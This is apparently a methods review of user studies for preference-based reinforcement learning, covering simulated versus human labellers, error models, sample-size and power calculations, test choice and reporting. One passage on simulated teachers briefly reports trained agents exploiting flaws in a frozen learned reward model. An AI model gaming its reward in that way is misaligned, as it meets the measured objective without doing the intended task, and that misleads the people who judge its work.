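Shin and colleagues write that the pooled answers did better than most individuals' answers, which is true of the first two rows but not the other three. They suggest that a larger pool gives the program better questions to choose from. That can't explain the first row, because 15 random answers from a pool of 600 are no more informative than 15 from a pool of 100. The pooled score in that row may be high by luck. It is 1.1 standard deviations above the average for the six people, and the Crawford-Howell test for comparing one result with a small group gives a p-value of 0.35.

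Pooling raised both the number of people and the number of available answers sixfold. To separate their effects, the researchers could have drawn a pool of 100 answers from all six people, about 17 from each, and compared it with one person's 100. The problem is worse in studies that train on every pooled answer, because an agent trained on 600 answers would probably beat one trained on 100 even if one person gave all 600.

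Pooling also turns six observations into one. With separate agents, random choice beat dropout with disagreement for all six people, by an average of 14 points (95% confidence interval 6 to 22). This is one of ten possible comparisons in the table, so the evidence is weaker than it would be for a comparison planned in advance. The pooled agents differ by a similar amount, 16 points, but this is a single observation, so without the individual results a reader could not tell whether the difference would hold for another person.

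### The case for simulated teachers

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that simulated teachers are suitable for developing PbRL methods and for testing which of a method's components matter, mainly because human and simulated labels gave similar results until the last round of questions. They call the gap that then appeared "especially concerning" and accept that conclusions from simulations may not carry over to people.

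The researchers think the gap arose because people find it hard to choose between clips once the robot is close to doing the task well. But the participants did not seem to be guessing, since their agreement rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They may instead have shared an idea of good standing or walking that differed from the built-in reward. The researchers graded every agent with that reward, so such a difference would have favoured the simulated teacher.

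Another possible cause is that the reward model stopped changing after the last round, while the agent trained for another 310,000 steps. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, agents persistently exploited flaws in the learned reward only when the researchers had frozen it. If the crowd's reward model had more such flaws, the agent had plenty of time to learn to exploit them.

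More basically, Metcalf and colleagues tested only one PbRL algorithm, so their study can't show whether simulations rank methods correctly. If human labels lowered every method's score by 0.2, the ranking would stay the same, but if they lowered one method's score more than another's, simulations could rank the wrong method first even when the average scores looked realistic. Testing this requires at least two methods, each trained with both human and simulated labels.

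Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, compared five methods of measuring a reward model's uncertainty, each with random questions and with questions chosen for information gain. With simulated labels, choosing the questions significantly improved three of the five methods. The ensemble improved by nearly five standard deviations. With the crowd labels that Yuan and colleagues had collected, choosing them improved none of the five methods. The crowd-label experiments used only five seeds per task instead of twelve, but five should be enough to detect an effect as large as the ensemble's.

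Zhou and Biyik think the likely reason is that people in the crowd had different preferences, though ordinary mistakes could also explain it. They measured how well the reward models predicted answers, not how well agents performed. Even so, a developer who relied on the simulations would have expected a benefit that did not appear with human labels.

Similar results with human and simulated labels can also mislead if the task hardly depends on the labels. Shin and colleagues trained agents on recorded behaviour and replaced the built-in reward with a constant, which contains no information about the task. On one set of recordings of the one-legged Hopper, the agent scored 1,193 with the constant and 1,152 with the built-in reward. A comparison of human and simulated labels on such a task would show no difference even if the human labels were random. In the maze that Shin and colleagues used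 for their pilot, the constant lowered the score from 134.6 to 30.5, so label quality could matter there.

### More realistic mistakes

Developers can add faults to a simulated teacher, and the standard ones come from B-Pref, a 2021 benchmark. The teacher may choose with some randomness, give more weight to the end of a clip, reverse a fixed share of its answers, skip uninformative pairs, or call similar clips equal. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) still uses adapted versions of all five.

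These faults can affect training very differently even when they produce the same number of mistakes. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao et al., 2025) explains that a teacher that chooses with some randomness errs mainly on close comparisons, while one that reverses a fixed share of its answers gets easy and hard comparisons wrong equally often.

Li and colleagues used a small vision-language model, an AI system that can interpret images, as the teacher in a pole-balancing task. It got 46% of the comparisons wrong, yet the agent's return was −201, compared with −2,237 when a simulated teacher made random mistakes at the same rate. Most of the model's mistakes involved images that looked much alike, so they did little harm. This makes it more plausible that the students in the RIME experiment could teach a backflip even though nearly 40% of their answers conflicted with the experts' reward function.

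Mistakes concentrated on certain pairs can also do more harm than random ones. On a simulated running task with 30% wrong answers, RIME scored 473 when the mistakes were random, but 182 when they fell on the pairs about which the reward model was least certain. A simulated teacher therefore has to match real people's error rate and make its mistakes on the same kinds of clips.

The pattern of mistakes can change which method performs best. Li and colleagues compared RIME with three algorithms that don't filter out mistakes, using eight kinds of mistakes at several rates. RIME was the best of the four in about 6% of settings on the running task, 37% with a two-legged walker and 44% with a four-legged one. If the four algorithms were equally good, each would be best in 25% of settings on average. RIME's filter can be useful, but a simulation with only one kind of mistake could make it look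 much better or worse than it would be with people.

People also behave in ways that a list of faults leaves out. In the Atari study, human labels gave better results than simulated ones in one of nine games, clearly worse results in three, and similar results in most of the others. The labellers had no experience of reinforcement learning, and the researchers had told them to judge only what they saw in each clip. They still seemed to prefer clips in which the agent was exploring in particular directions, perhaps to encourage it. This preference trapped some agents in repetitive behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, the labellers also penalised the character's death, although the game's score does not.

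### Which questions need people

A simulated teacher is enough to answer many questions about the software. Researchers can use one to find programming errors, see what happens when they remove part of a method, or measure how much returns vary between seeds. They can also test how a particular kind of mistake affects a method, as Li and colleagues did, and the result is reliable for that kind of mistake whether or not real people make it. If a method fails even with perfect answers, there is little reason to test it with participants. However, the human advantage after the first round in Metcalf and colleagues' study shows that perfect answers are not always the best ones for training.

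Only a study with people can measure how long the questions take, how tiring they are, and whether a person can see any difference between the two clips. Tasks without a built-in reward, such as the humanlike jump in the ICPL study, also need human participants. The variance formula for people and runs requires both the variation between runs and how much a method's benefit differs between people, and a simulation can estimate only the first.

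Researchers therefore need several people who each train separate agents with both methods to find out whether a new method's advantage holds for real users. A crowd that votes on every label can't replace them, because it produces one set of answers however many people take part. Recorded human answers can still improve the simulations if researchers check both which clips people misjudge and how often. Li and colleagues simulated several kinds of mistakes and plan user studies to learn how often non-experts make them.

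## Choosing the sample size and the test

Before recruiting participants, a researcher comparing two methods has to decide whom the claim is about, how small a difference would still matter, and how to analyse the results. The researcher can then calculate how many participants are needed from these decisions and an estimate of how much the results will vary. The calculation takes minutes, but its reliability depends on the numbers used.

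### From a claim to a number of people

Suppose the claim is that novices who give 48 answers train better pole-balancing agents with a new method than with an old one. Participants then can't be authors or anyone who has used the simulator, and the unit of analysis is the person. The unit can also be a group. For a study where three people talked to a robot together, *How Many Participants Should I Recruit?*, a guide from a University of Chicago robotics laboratory, counts each group as one data point because people in the same conversation influence each other.

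The fictional study of seven people can serve as a pilot. The old method averaged 400 points, and the researcher decides that a gain below 40 points would not be worth switching for. One way to justify this threshold is to convert it into labelling effort. If the old method would need ten more answers to gain 40 points, 40 points are worth about ten answers. A difference in points is easier to judge than a standardised one, as Wang, Eiselmayer and colleagues (2020) also point out in *Argus*, a paper on software for planning experiments.

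Each person can train an agent with both methods, so the researcher chooses a paired design in which half of the participants start with one method and half with the other.

The variation is harder to estimate. In the pilot, the standard deviation of the differences was 63 points, but with seven people the 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from 41 to 139. Using 63 would make the study too small more than half the time. A more cautious choice is the upper limit of a one-sided 80% confidence interval, which is 63.2 × √(6 / 3.07), or 88 points. (The 3.07 is the value that a chi-squared variable with six degrees of freedom exceeds 80% of the time.) The researcher rounds this up to 90.

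The standardised effect to plan for is therefore d = 40 / 90 = 0.44. For a paired t-test with 80% power at the two-sided 5% level, a good approximation is

n = 7.85 / d² + 2

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the normal cut-offs for 5% significance and 80% power. The answer is 39.7 + 2, which rounds up to 42 people. If sessions were as long as Muslimani and Taylor's, that would take 42 to 63 hours.

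Training more agents per person may reduce the number of people needed, because the standard deviation of 90 points includes chance variation in training. Suppose experiments with a simulated teacher show a standard deviation of 50 points between seeds. Two runs per person then contribute 2 × 50² = 5,000 to the variance of 8,100, leaving 3,100 for differences between people. If the researcher trains four agents per method on each person's recorded answers, the variance falls to 3,100 + 5,000 / 4 = 4,350. The standard deviation is then 66 points, d is 0.61, and 24 people are enough. This works only if both methods can learn from recorded answers, as in the R4 user study.

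Averaging has a similar effect in psychology. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, calculated effect sizes from several replication studies in which people responded many times under each condition. The average d was 0.24 with one response per condition and 0.76 when all of a person's responses in each condition were averaged.

Finally, the researcher writes down the main outcome, the test, the exclusion rule and the treatment of failed runs before the first session. It is also safer to choose a few background variables, such as age, in advance and keep them than to drop those without significant effects. The University of Chicago guide suggests dropping them one at a time for more complex models, but the final model then depends on the data, and its p-values can no longer be interpreted in the usual way.

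### Sample sizes for common comparisons

The table gives the number of people for 80% power at the two-sided 5% level.

| True d | Paired design, total people | Separate groups, people per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 199 | 394 |
| 0.4 | 52 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 34 | 64 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 26 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 17 |

To detect a d of 0.5, a paired study needs 34 people for 80% power and 44 for 90%. If it tests two outcomes with a Bonferroni correction, it needs 41 people for 80% power on each.

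As before, d is measured in standard deviations of the differences for a paired design and of the scores for separate groups. If both methods' scores vary equally and a person's two scores have a correlation of r, the two versions are related by

d (paired) = d (groups) / √(2 × (1 − r))

The effect size for two groups, d, equals the effect size for paired scores, d_z, when the correlation r between each person's two scores is 0.5. Bartlett and colleagues give an example in which comparing a robot tutor with a human one needs 152 people in two groups, but only 40 if everyone tries both. They use 0.46 as the effect size in both calculations, so they implicitly assume that r is 0.5. If r were 0, the paired study would need 77 people, about half as many as the two-group study.

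The formula also explains a common mistake with G*Power, a free program for calculating sample sizes. Brysbaert shows that if a user enters an effect of 0.4 and a correlation of 0.95 for a repeated-measures analysis, the program gives a sample size of eight. The program treats 0.4 as the groups version of d and converts it to 1.26, but a user who meant the paired version needs 52 people.

Other claims need other numbers.

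| Claim | True situation | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| The new method wins for most people (sign test) | It wins for 90% | 12 |
| | It wins for 80% | 20 |
| | It wins for 70% | 49 |
| The methods differ by less than 0.5 standard deviations | No difference | 36 |
| The methods differ by less than 0.2 standard deviations | No difference | 215 |
| The advantage differs between experts and novices | It differs by 0.8 standard deviations | 26 of each |

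Counting wins is convenient but discards the size of each person's difference between the two conditions. If these differences follow a bell curve, a paired t-test needs 14 people for a win rate of 80% and 31 for a win rate of 70%.

The rows on small differences are for equivalence tests and assume that the methods are exactly equal. If the true difference were 0.1 standard deviations, a test with 36 people and a limit of 0.5 standard deviations would have 73% power instead of 80%.

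For the last row, no number of novices would give 80% power with twelve or fewer experts, because the experts' average would be too uncertain.

### Why pilots and published effects mislead

A pilot is reasonable for estimating the variation, if the researcher allows for its uncertainty, but poor for estimating the effect. If the true d is 0.5, the middle 80% of seven-person pilots give an observed d between about 0 and 1.2. A researcher who took the observed d as the true one would recruit eight people at the top of that range and many thousands at the bottom. Researchers would probably drop a project after a disappointing pilot, so the studies that go ahead tend to be those whose pilots overestimated the effect. Brysbaert calls pilots "next to worthless" for estimating effects, though good for testing the procedure.

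Published effects have the same problem. The University of Chicago guide recommends taking the effect size from a similar published study, or assuming a medium effect if there is none. But Brysbaert cites a project that tried to replicate 28 psychology findings and obtained an average d of 0.15, compared with 0.6 in the original studies. A paired study planned for a d of 0.6 would recruit 24 people and have only 11% power if the true d were 0.15.

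Brysbaert's default is an effect size of d = 0.4, roughly the average in psychology. There is no good reason to expect the same average for training algorithms, so the smallest difference that matters is a better starting point. If that difference is also uncertain, Wang and colleagues suggest calculating power for several scenarios, from the most optimistic effect to the smallest useful one. The researcher can then see, before spending any money, whether the study has enough power only in the most optimistic scenario.

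Labels such as "medium" can also hide how large an assumed effect is. *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues, 2026) studied how a robot's replies affect the people working with it. The researchers calculated that they needed 27 people, got 28 from a simulation, and recruited 32. This is better planning than most robotics studies report. But the calculation used an effect size of 0.25, which they describe as medium to large. On the scale that reproduces their 27, this equals a d of 1.0 between two equal groups. The calculation also assumed a one-sided test, while the published p-values are two-sided. A two-sided test would have needed 34 people.

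### Simulating the study before running it

Power formulas usually assume normally distributed data and leave out practice, fatigue and failed runs. Wang and colleagues built their software partly because standard calculators leave out such effects. A researcher can include them by simulating the whole study many times. The estimated power is the share of simulations in which the planned test gives a significant result.

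```
repeat 10,000 times:
    for each of n people:
        skill   = random draw for this person
        benefit = 40 + random draw (SD between people)
        assign the order: odd-numbered people start with the old method
        for each method:
            score = 400 + skill + random draw (SD between seeds)
            if this is the new method: add benefit
            if this method comes second: add the practice effect
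            with probability f: replace score with 0 (a failed run)
        difference = new score - old score
    run the planned test on the n differences
    if p < 0.05 in favour of the new method: add 1 to the count
power = count / 10,000
```

With the numbers from the example, 42 people give 80% power if there is no practice effect and there are no failures. If practice adds 50 points to whichever method comes second, the differences vary more, and the power of an ordinary paired t-test falls to about 69%. The researcher can recover almost all of the lost power by averaging the differences within each order and then taking the mean of the two averages. This cancels the practice effect, and the standard error then comes from the variation within each order.

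If 5% of runs with either method fail and end at zero, the t-test's power falls below 40%, because a single failure changes the difference between a person's scores with the two methods by over 400 points. A sign test would have about 50% power, since it counts each failure as only one loss. Without failures, the t-test would be the better choice.

A second simulation should set the average benefit to zero and count significant results in both directions. If much more than 5% of the simulated studies give a significant result, the planned test is unsuitable for this kind of data.

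### Comparing the tests

The sign-flip permutation test is a useful alternative to the t-test in small studies. Like the Wilcoxon test, it goes through every possible combination of signs for the differences, but it uses the differences themselves instead of their ranks. It assumes that the two methods' results are interchangeable if the methods are equally good. The p-value is the share of combinations that give an average difference at least as far from zero as the observed average.

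In the seven-person study, the differences were 150, 90, 20, −40, 110, 60 and 30, which add up to 420. If all were positive, they would add up to 500, and making a difference negative lowers the total by twice its size. The total is therefore 420 or more only when the sizes of the negative differences add up to at most 40. Four of the 128 possible combinations of signs meet this condition: none negative, or only the 20, the 30 or the 40. Another four give −420 or less. The p-value is therefore 8/128, or 0.0625, compared with 0.046 for the t-test, 0.078 for the Wilcoxon test and 0.125 for the sign test. With larger samples, a computer can try 10,000 random combinations instead of all of them.

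| Test | Main assumption | Behaviour with fewer than 20 people |
|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | Differences roughly follow a bell curve | Works well if they do; a few extreme values can hide a real benefit |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | Differences are symmetric around zero if the methods are equal | Loses little power; can't be significant with five people |
| Sign-flip permutation | Same as Wilcoxon | Exact false-positive rate; same minimum of six people; sensitive to extreme values |
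| Mixed-effects model | Bell curves for both people and runs, and a correct model | Needs a small-sample correction; may fail to fit |
| Bootstrap | The sample resembles the population | Intervals are usually too short |
| Bayesian hierarchical model | A correct model and reasonable prior assumptions | Works with any number, but the prior can strongly affect the answer |

Outliers can affect the Wilcoxon test more than many researchers assume. In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people each use three preference-learning methods in random order. On a task with objects on a table, the median correlation between the learned and the intended reward was 0.97 with the new method and 0.75 with one of the older ones, but the difference was not significant. They mention a few outliers, which could explain this result. If 19 of the 25 people did slightly better with the new method and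 the other six did much worse, the six losses would take the highest ranks, 20 to 25, and the Wilcoxon p-value would be about 0.46. A sign test on the same data would give 0.015. Both results are valid, but they differ because the Wilcoxon test gives more weight to larger differences, while the sign test uses only their direction.

A mixed-effects model analyses every run at once and estimates the variation between people and between runs separately. It is most useful when people have different numbers of runs. With equal numbers, it gives the same answer as a paired t-test on each person's average, provided it lets the benefit differ from person to person. If it lets only the overall score differ, it treats extra runs as extra people. The model also needs a small-sample correction, such as Kenward-Roger or Satterthwaite. With seven people and no correction, the software uses a cut-off of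 1.96 instead of 2.447, which raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 10%.

Such models can also fail without an obvious warning. Zhang and colleagues used one to analyse people's ratings of their own effort. Four of its seven coefficients have the same standard error, 0.002, while the other three range from 0.8 to 1.9. With 32 people answering on a five-point scale, a standard error of 0.002 isn't believable. The fitting procedure probably failed, so the p-values below 0.001 for those four coefficients aren't reliable.

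The bootstrap draws new samples from the observed differences, with replacement, and uses the middle 95% of their averages as an interval. With seven people, this interval is about a quarter shorter than the one from a t-test and contains the true average about 88% of the time instead of 95%. With twenty people, it contains the true average about 93% of the time. More resampling does not help, because the error comes from the small number of people.

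Bayesian methods start with a range of plausible values, called a prior, and update it with the data. In *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications*, Campos and Adorno (2024) apply a Bayesian method to paired differences. They describe the differences with a curve that allows for more extreme values than a bell curve, and set a range of differences too small to matter. If the 95% interval of most credible values lies entirely inside that range, they treat the methods as equal in practice, and if it lies entirely outside, they conclude that the methods differ. Otherwise they call the data insufficient, which makes it harder to mistake an inconclusive result from a small study for evidence that the methods are equal.

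Bayesian methods do not solve the problem of small samples. Brysbaert found that a standard Bayesian test needs 100 people to have an 80% chance of finding strong evidence for a paired d of 0.4, compared with 52 for a t-test, mainly because the Bayesian test uses a stricter standard of evidence. With very few people, a hierarchical model's results also depend on the prior for how much people differ, so it is worth repeating the analysis with other priors.

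### A default for each kind of outcome

For **continuous outcomes** such as final return, the researcher averages each person's runs under each method, subtracts one average from the other, and uses a paired t-test with a 95% confidence interval. With fewer than about fifteen people, the sign-flip test is a safer main test because it doesn't assume the differences are normally distributed. If runs often fail, a rank or sign test may have more power, but it measures how often or how consistently the new method wins, not its average benefit. The researcher should then also report the average return and the number of failures.

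For win counts, an exact sign test is enough, with an exact confidence interval for the win rate. For success or failure on a task, the test uses only the people whose two agents had different outcomes. If both agents succeed for 30 of 42 people and both fail for two, the test uses only the remaining ten people.

**Questionnaire scales.** If several questions measure the same thing, the researcher adds up each person's answers for each method and applies a Wilcoxon or sign-flip test to the differences between the two methods' totals. Tung and colleagues used Wilcoxon tests for their workload questionnaire, with Holm's correction because they compared several pairs of methods. The step from "disagree" to "neutral" may not equal the step from "agree" to "strongly agree", so an average difference in points is hard to interpret. The sign-flip test still has the right false-positive rate if the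 two methods' answers are interchangeable. With larger samples, researchers can use an ordinal model, which estimates the distances between the answers instead of assuming they are equal. Zhang and colleagues used this approach, as did Campos and Adorno.

### Stopping early without inflating errors

The chance of a false positive rises if researchers check the results partway through and add people when the p-value is slightly too high, which they are often tempted to do. Testing at the 5% level after 24 people and again after 48 gives a false-positive rate of about 8%, and five evenly spaced tests give about 14%. Wang and colleagues note that adding participants until the result is significant counts as malpractice.

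A sequential design allows early checks, but the researcher fixes their number in advance and uses a stricter cut-off. With two equally spaced checks, Pocock's method requires a p-value below 0.0294 at each, which keeps the overall false-positive rate at about 5%. The researcher in the example could plan for 48 people, test after 24, and stop there if the result is significant.

| True average benefit | People in a fixed design | Average number in the sequential design |
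|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 47 |
| 40 points | 42 | 37 |
| 80 points | 42 | 25 |

The maximum sample size is six people larger than in the fixed design, but the study needs far fewer people if the benefit is large. This suits PbRL, where researchers don't know in advance whether to expect a small or large improvement. They can also plan to stop if the first half of the study makes a useful benefit very unlikely. A study that stops early for benefit tends to do so when the estimate happens to be high, so it will exaggerate the benefit more than a full-length study would, and its confidence interval will be wider.

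### When a few people are enough

A handful of people is enough to show a very large difference. If an old method fails for everyone and a new one succeeds for everyone, a sign test with six people is significant. Showing that something is possible takes only one success, as with Kim and colleagues' double backflip.

Smith and Little (2018) defend small samples on different grounds in *Small is beautiful*. They argue that measuring a few people thoroughly often teaches researchers more than measuring many people briefly. Hermann Ebbinghaus discovered the law of forgetting in the nineteenth century by testing only himself, and vision scientists still publish studies of two or three observers, who are often members of the laboratory. Smith and Little see no sign of a replication crisis in vision science, and they regard each person in such a study as a complete replication of the experiment.

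They illustrate the point with simulated response times for four people, each with 400 trials in every condition, and test whether two experimental factors interact. Testing each person separately detected real interactions over 90% of the time. A standard group analysis did as well only when all four people had the interaction. When one of them lacked it, the power of the group analysis fell to about 30%, and its average masked the difference between people.

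Smith and Little add that an experimenter who finds an effect in 10 of 12 people can apply a binomial test to this count. Against a 50% chance for each person, the two-sided p-value is 0.039, which is evidence that most people show the effect. Testing against 50% is a demanding standard if the question is only whether anyone shows the effect. If nobody had a real effect, each person's test would still be significant 5% of the time, and the chance of three or more significant results among 12 people would be 2%.

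This defence depends on conditions that PbRL studies rarely meet. Smith and Little recommend more participants when the goal is to estimate an average for a population, when measuring people changes them, or when each person can provide only limited data. A participant in a PbRL study may answer hundreds of questions, but those answers usually produce only one measurement of how well each method works, its return.

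A researcher could collect more returns from each person. In the example, four people could each train ten pairs of agents, which takes 40 sessions, about as many as testing 42 people once. The standard error for one person's benefit would be √(5,000 / 10), or 22 points, so the study could show whether a particular person gained 80 points or none. But the standard error for the average benefit across people would be √((3,100 + 500) / 4), or 30 points, compared with 14 points for 42 people. The four people would also no longer be novices by the tenth session. Practised observers are an advantage in vision research, which aims to find the limits of the visual system, but they can't show a developer how a method works for newcomers.

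Intensive studies of a few people are therefore a good choice when the claim is about individuals, the outcome is easy to measure many times, and practice has little effect or is part of the question. Labelling speed is easy to measure repeatedly, since one session can provide hundreds of response times. A study of experienced annotators who train agents every week might meet all three conditions. Kyonka points out in *Tutorial* that researchers can do a power analysis for such studies too.

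Practical limits can also justify a small sample. Bartlett and colleagues accept an underpowered study when the population is hard to reach or when the study prepares for a larger one, as long as the researchers explain why they could not recruit more people. They also advise ethics committees to consider whether researchers can learn enough from the study to justify the participants' time.

### Reporting checklist

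- The population, how the researchers recruited people, and what each participant knew about the task, the simulator and the method
- The main outcome, the smallest difference that matters, and the reason for choosing it
- The planned number of people, the assumed variation and its source, and any rule for stopping early
- The design, the order of the methods, and whether participants knew which method they were using
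- The number of people, runs per person and answers per run for each method and task
- The unit of analysis and the exact test, including whether it was one-sided or two-sided
- The average difference in the original units, with a 95% confidence interval and an exact p-value
- Every person's result with each method, in a table or data file that links the two scores
- All failed runs, exclusions and ties, with the rule for handling them
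- Every outcome tested, any correction for multiple tests, and any change to the plan after the first session
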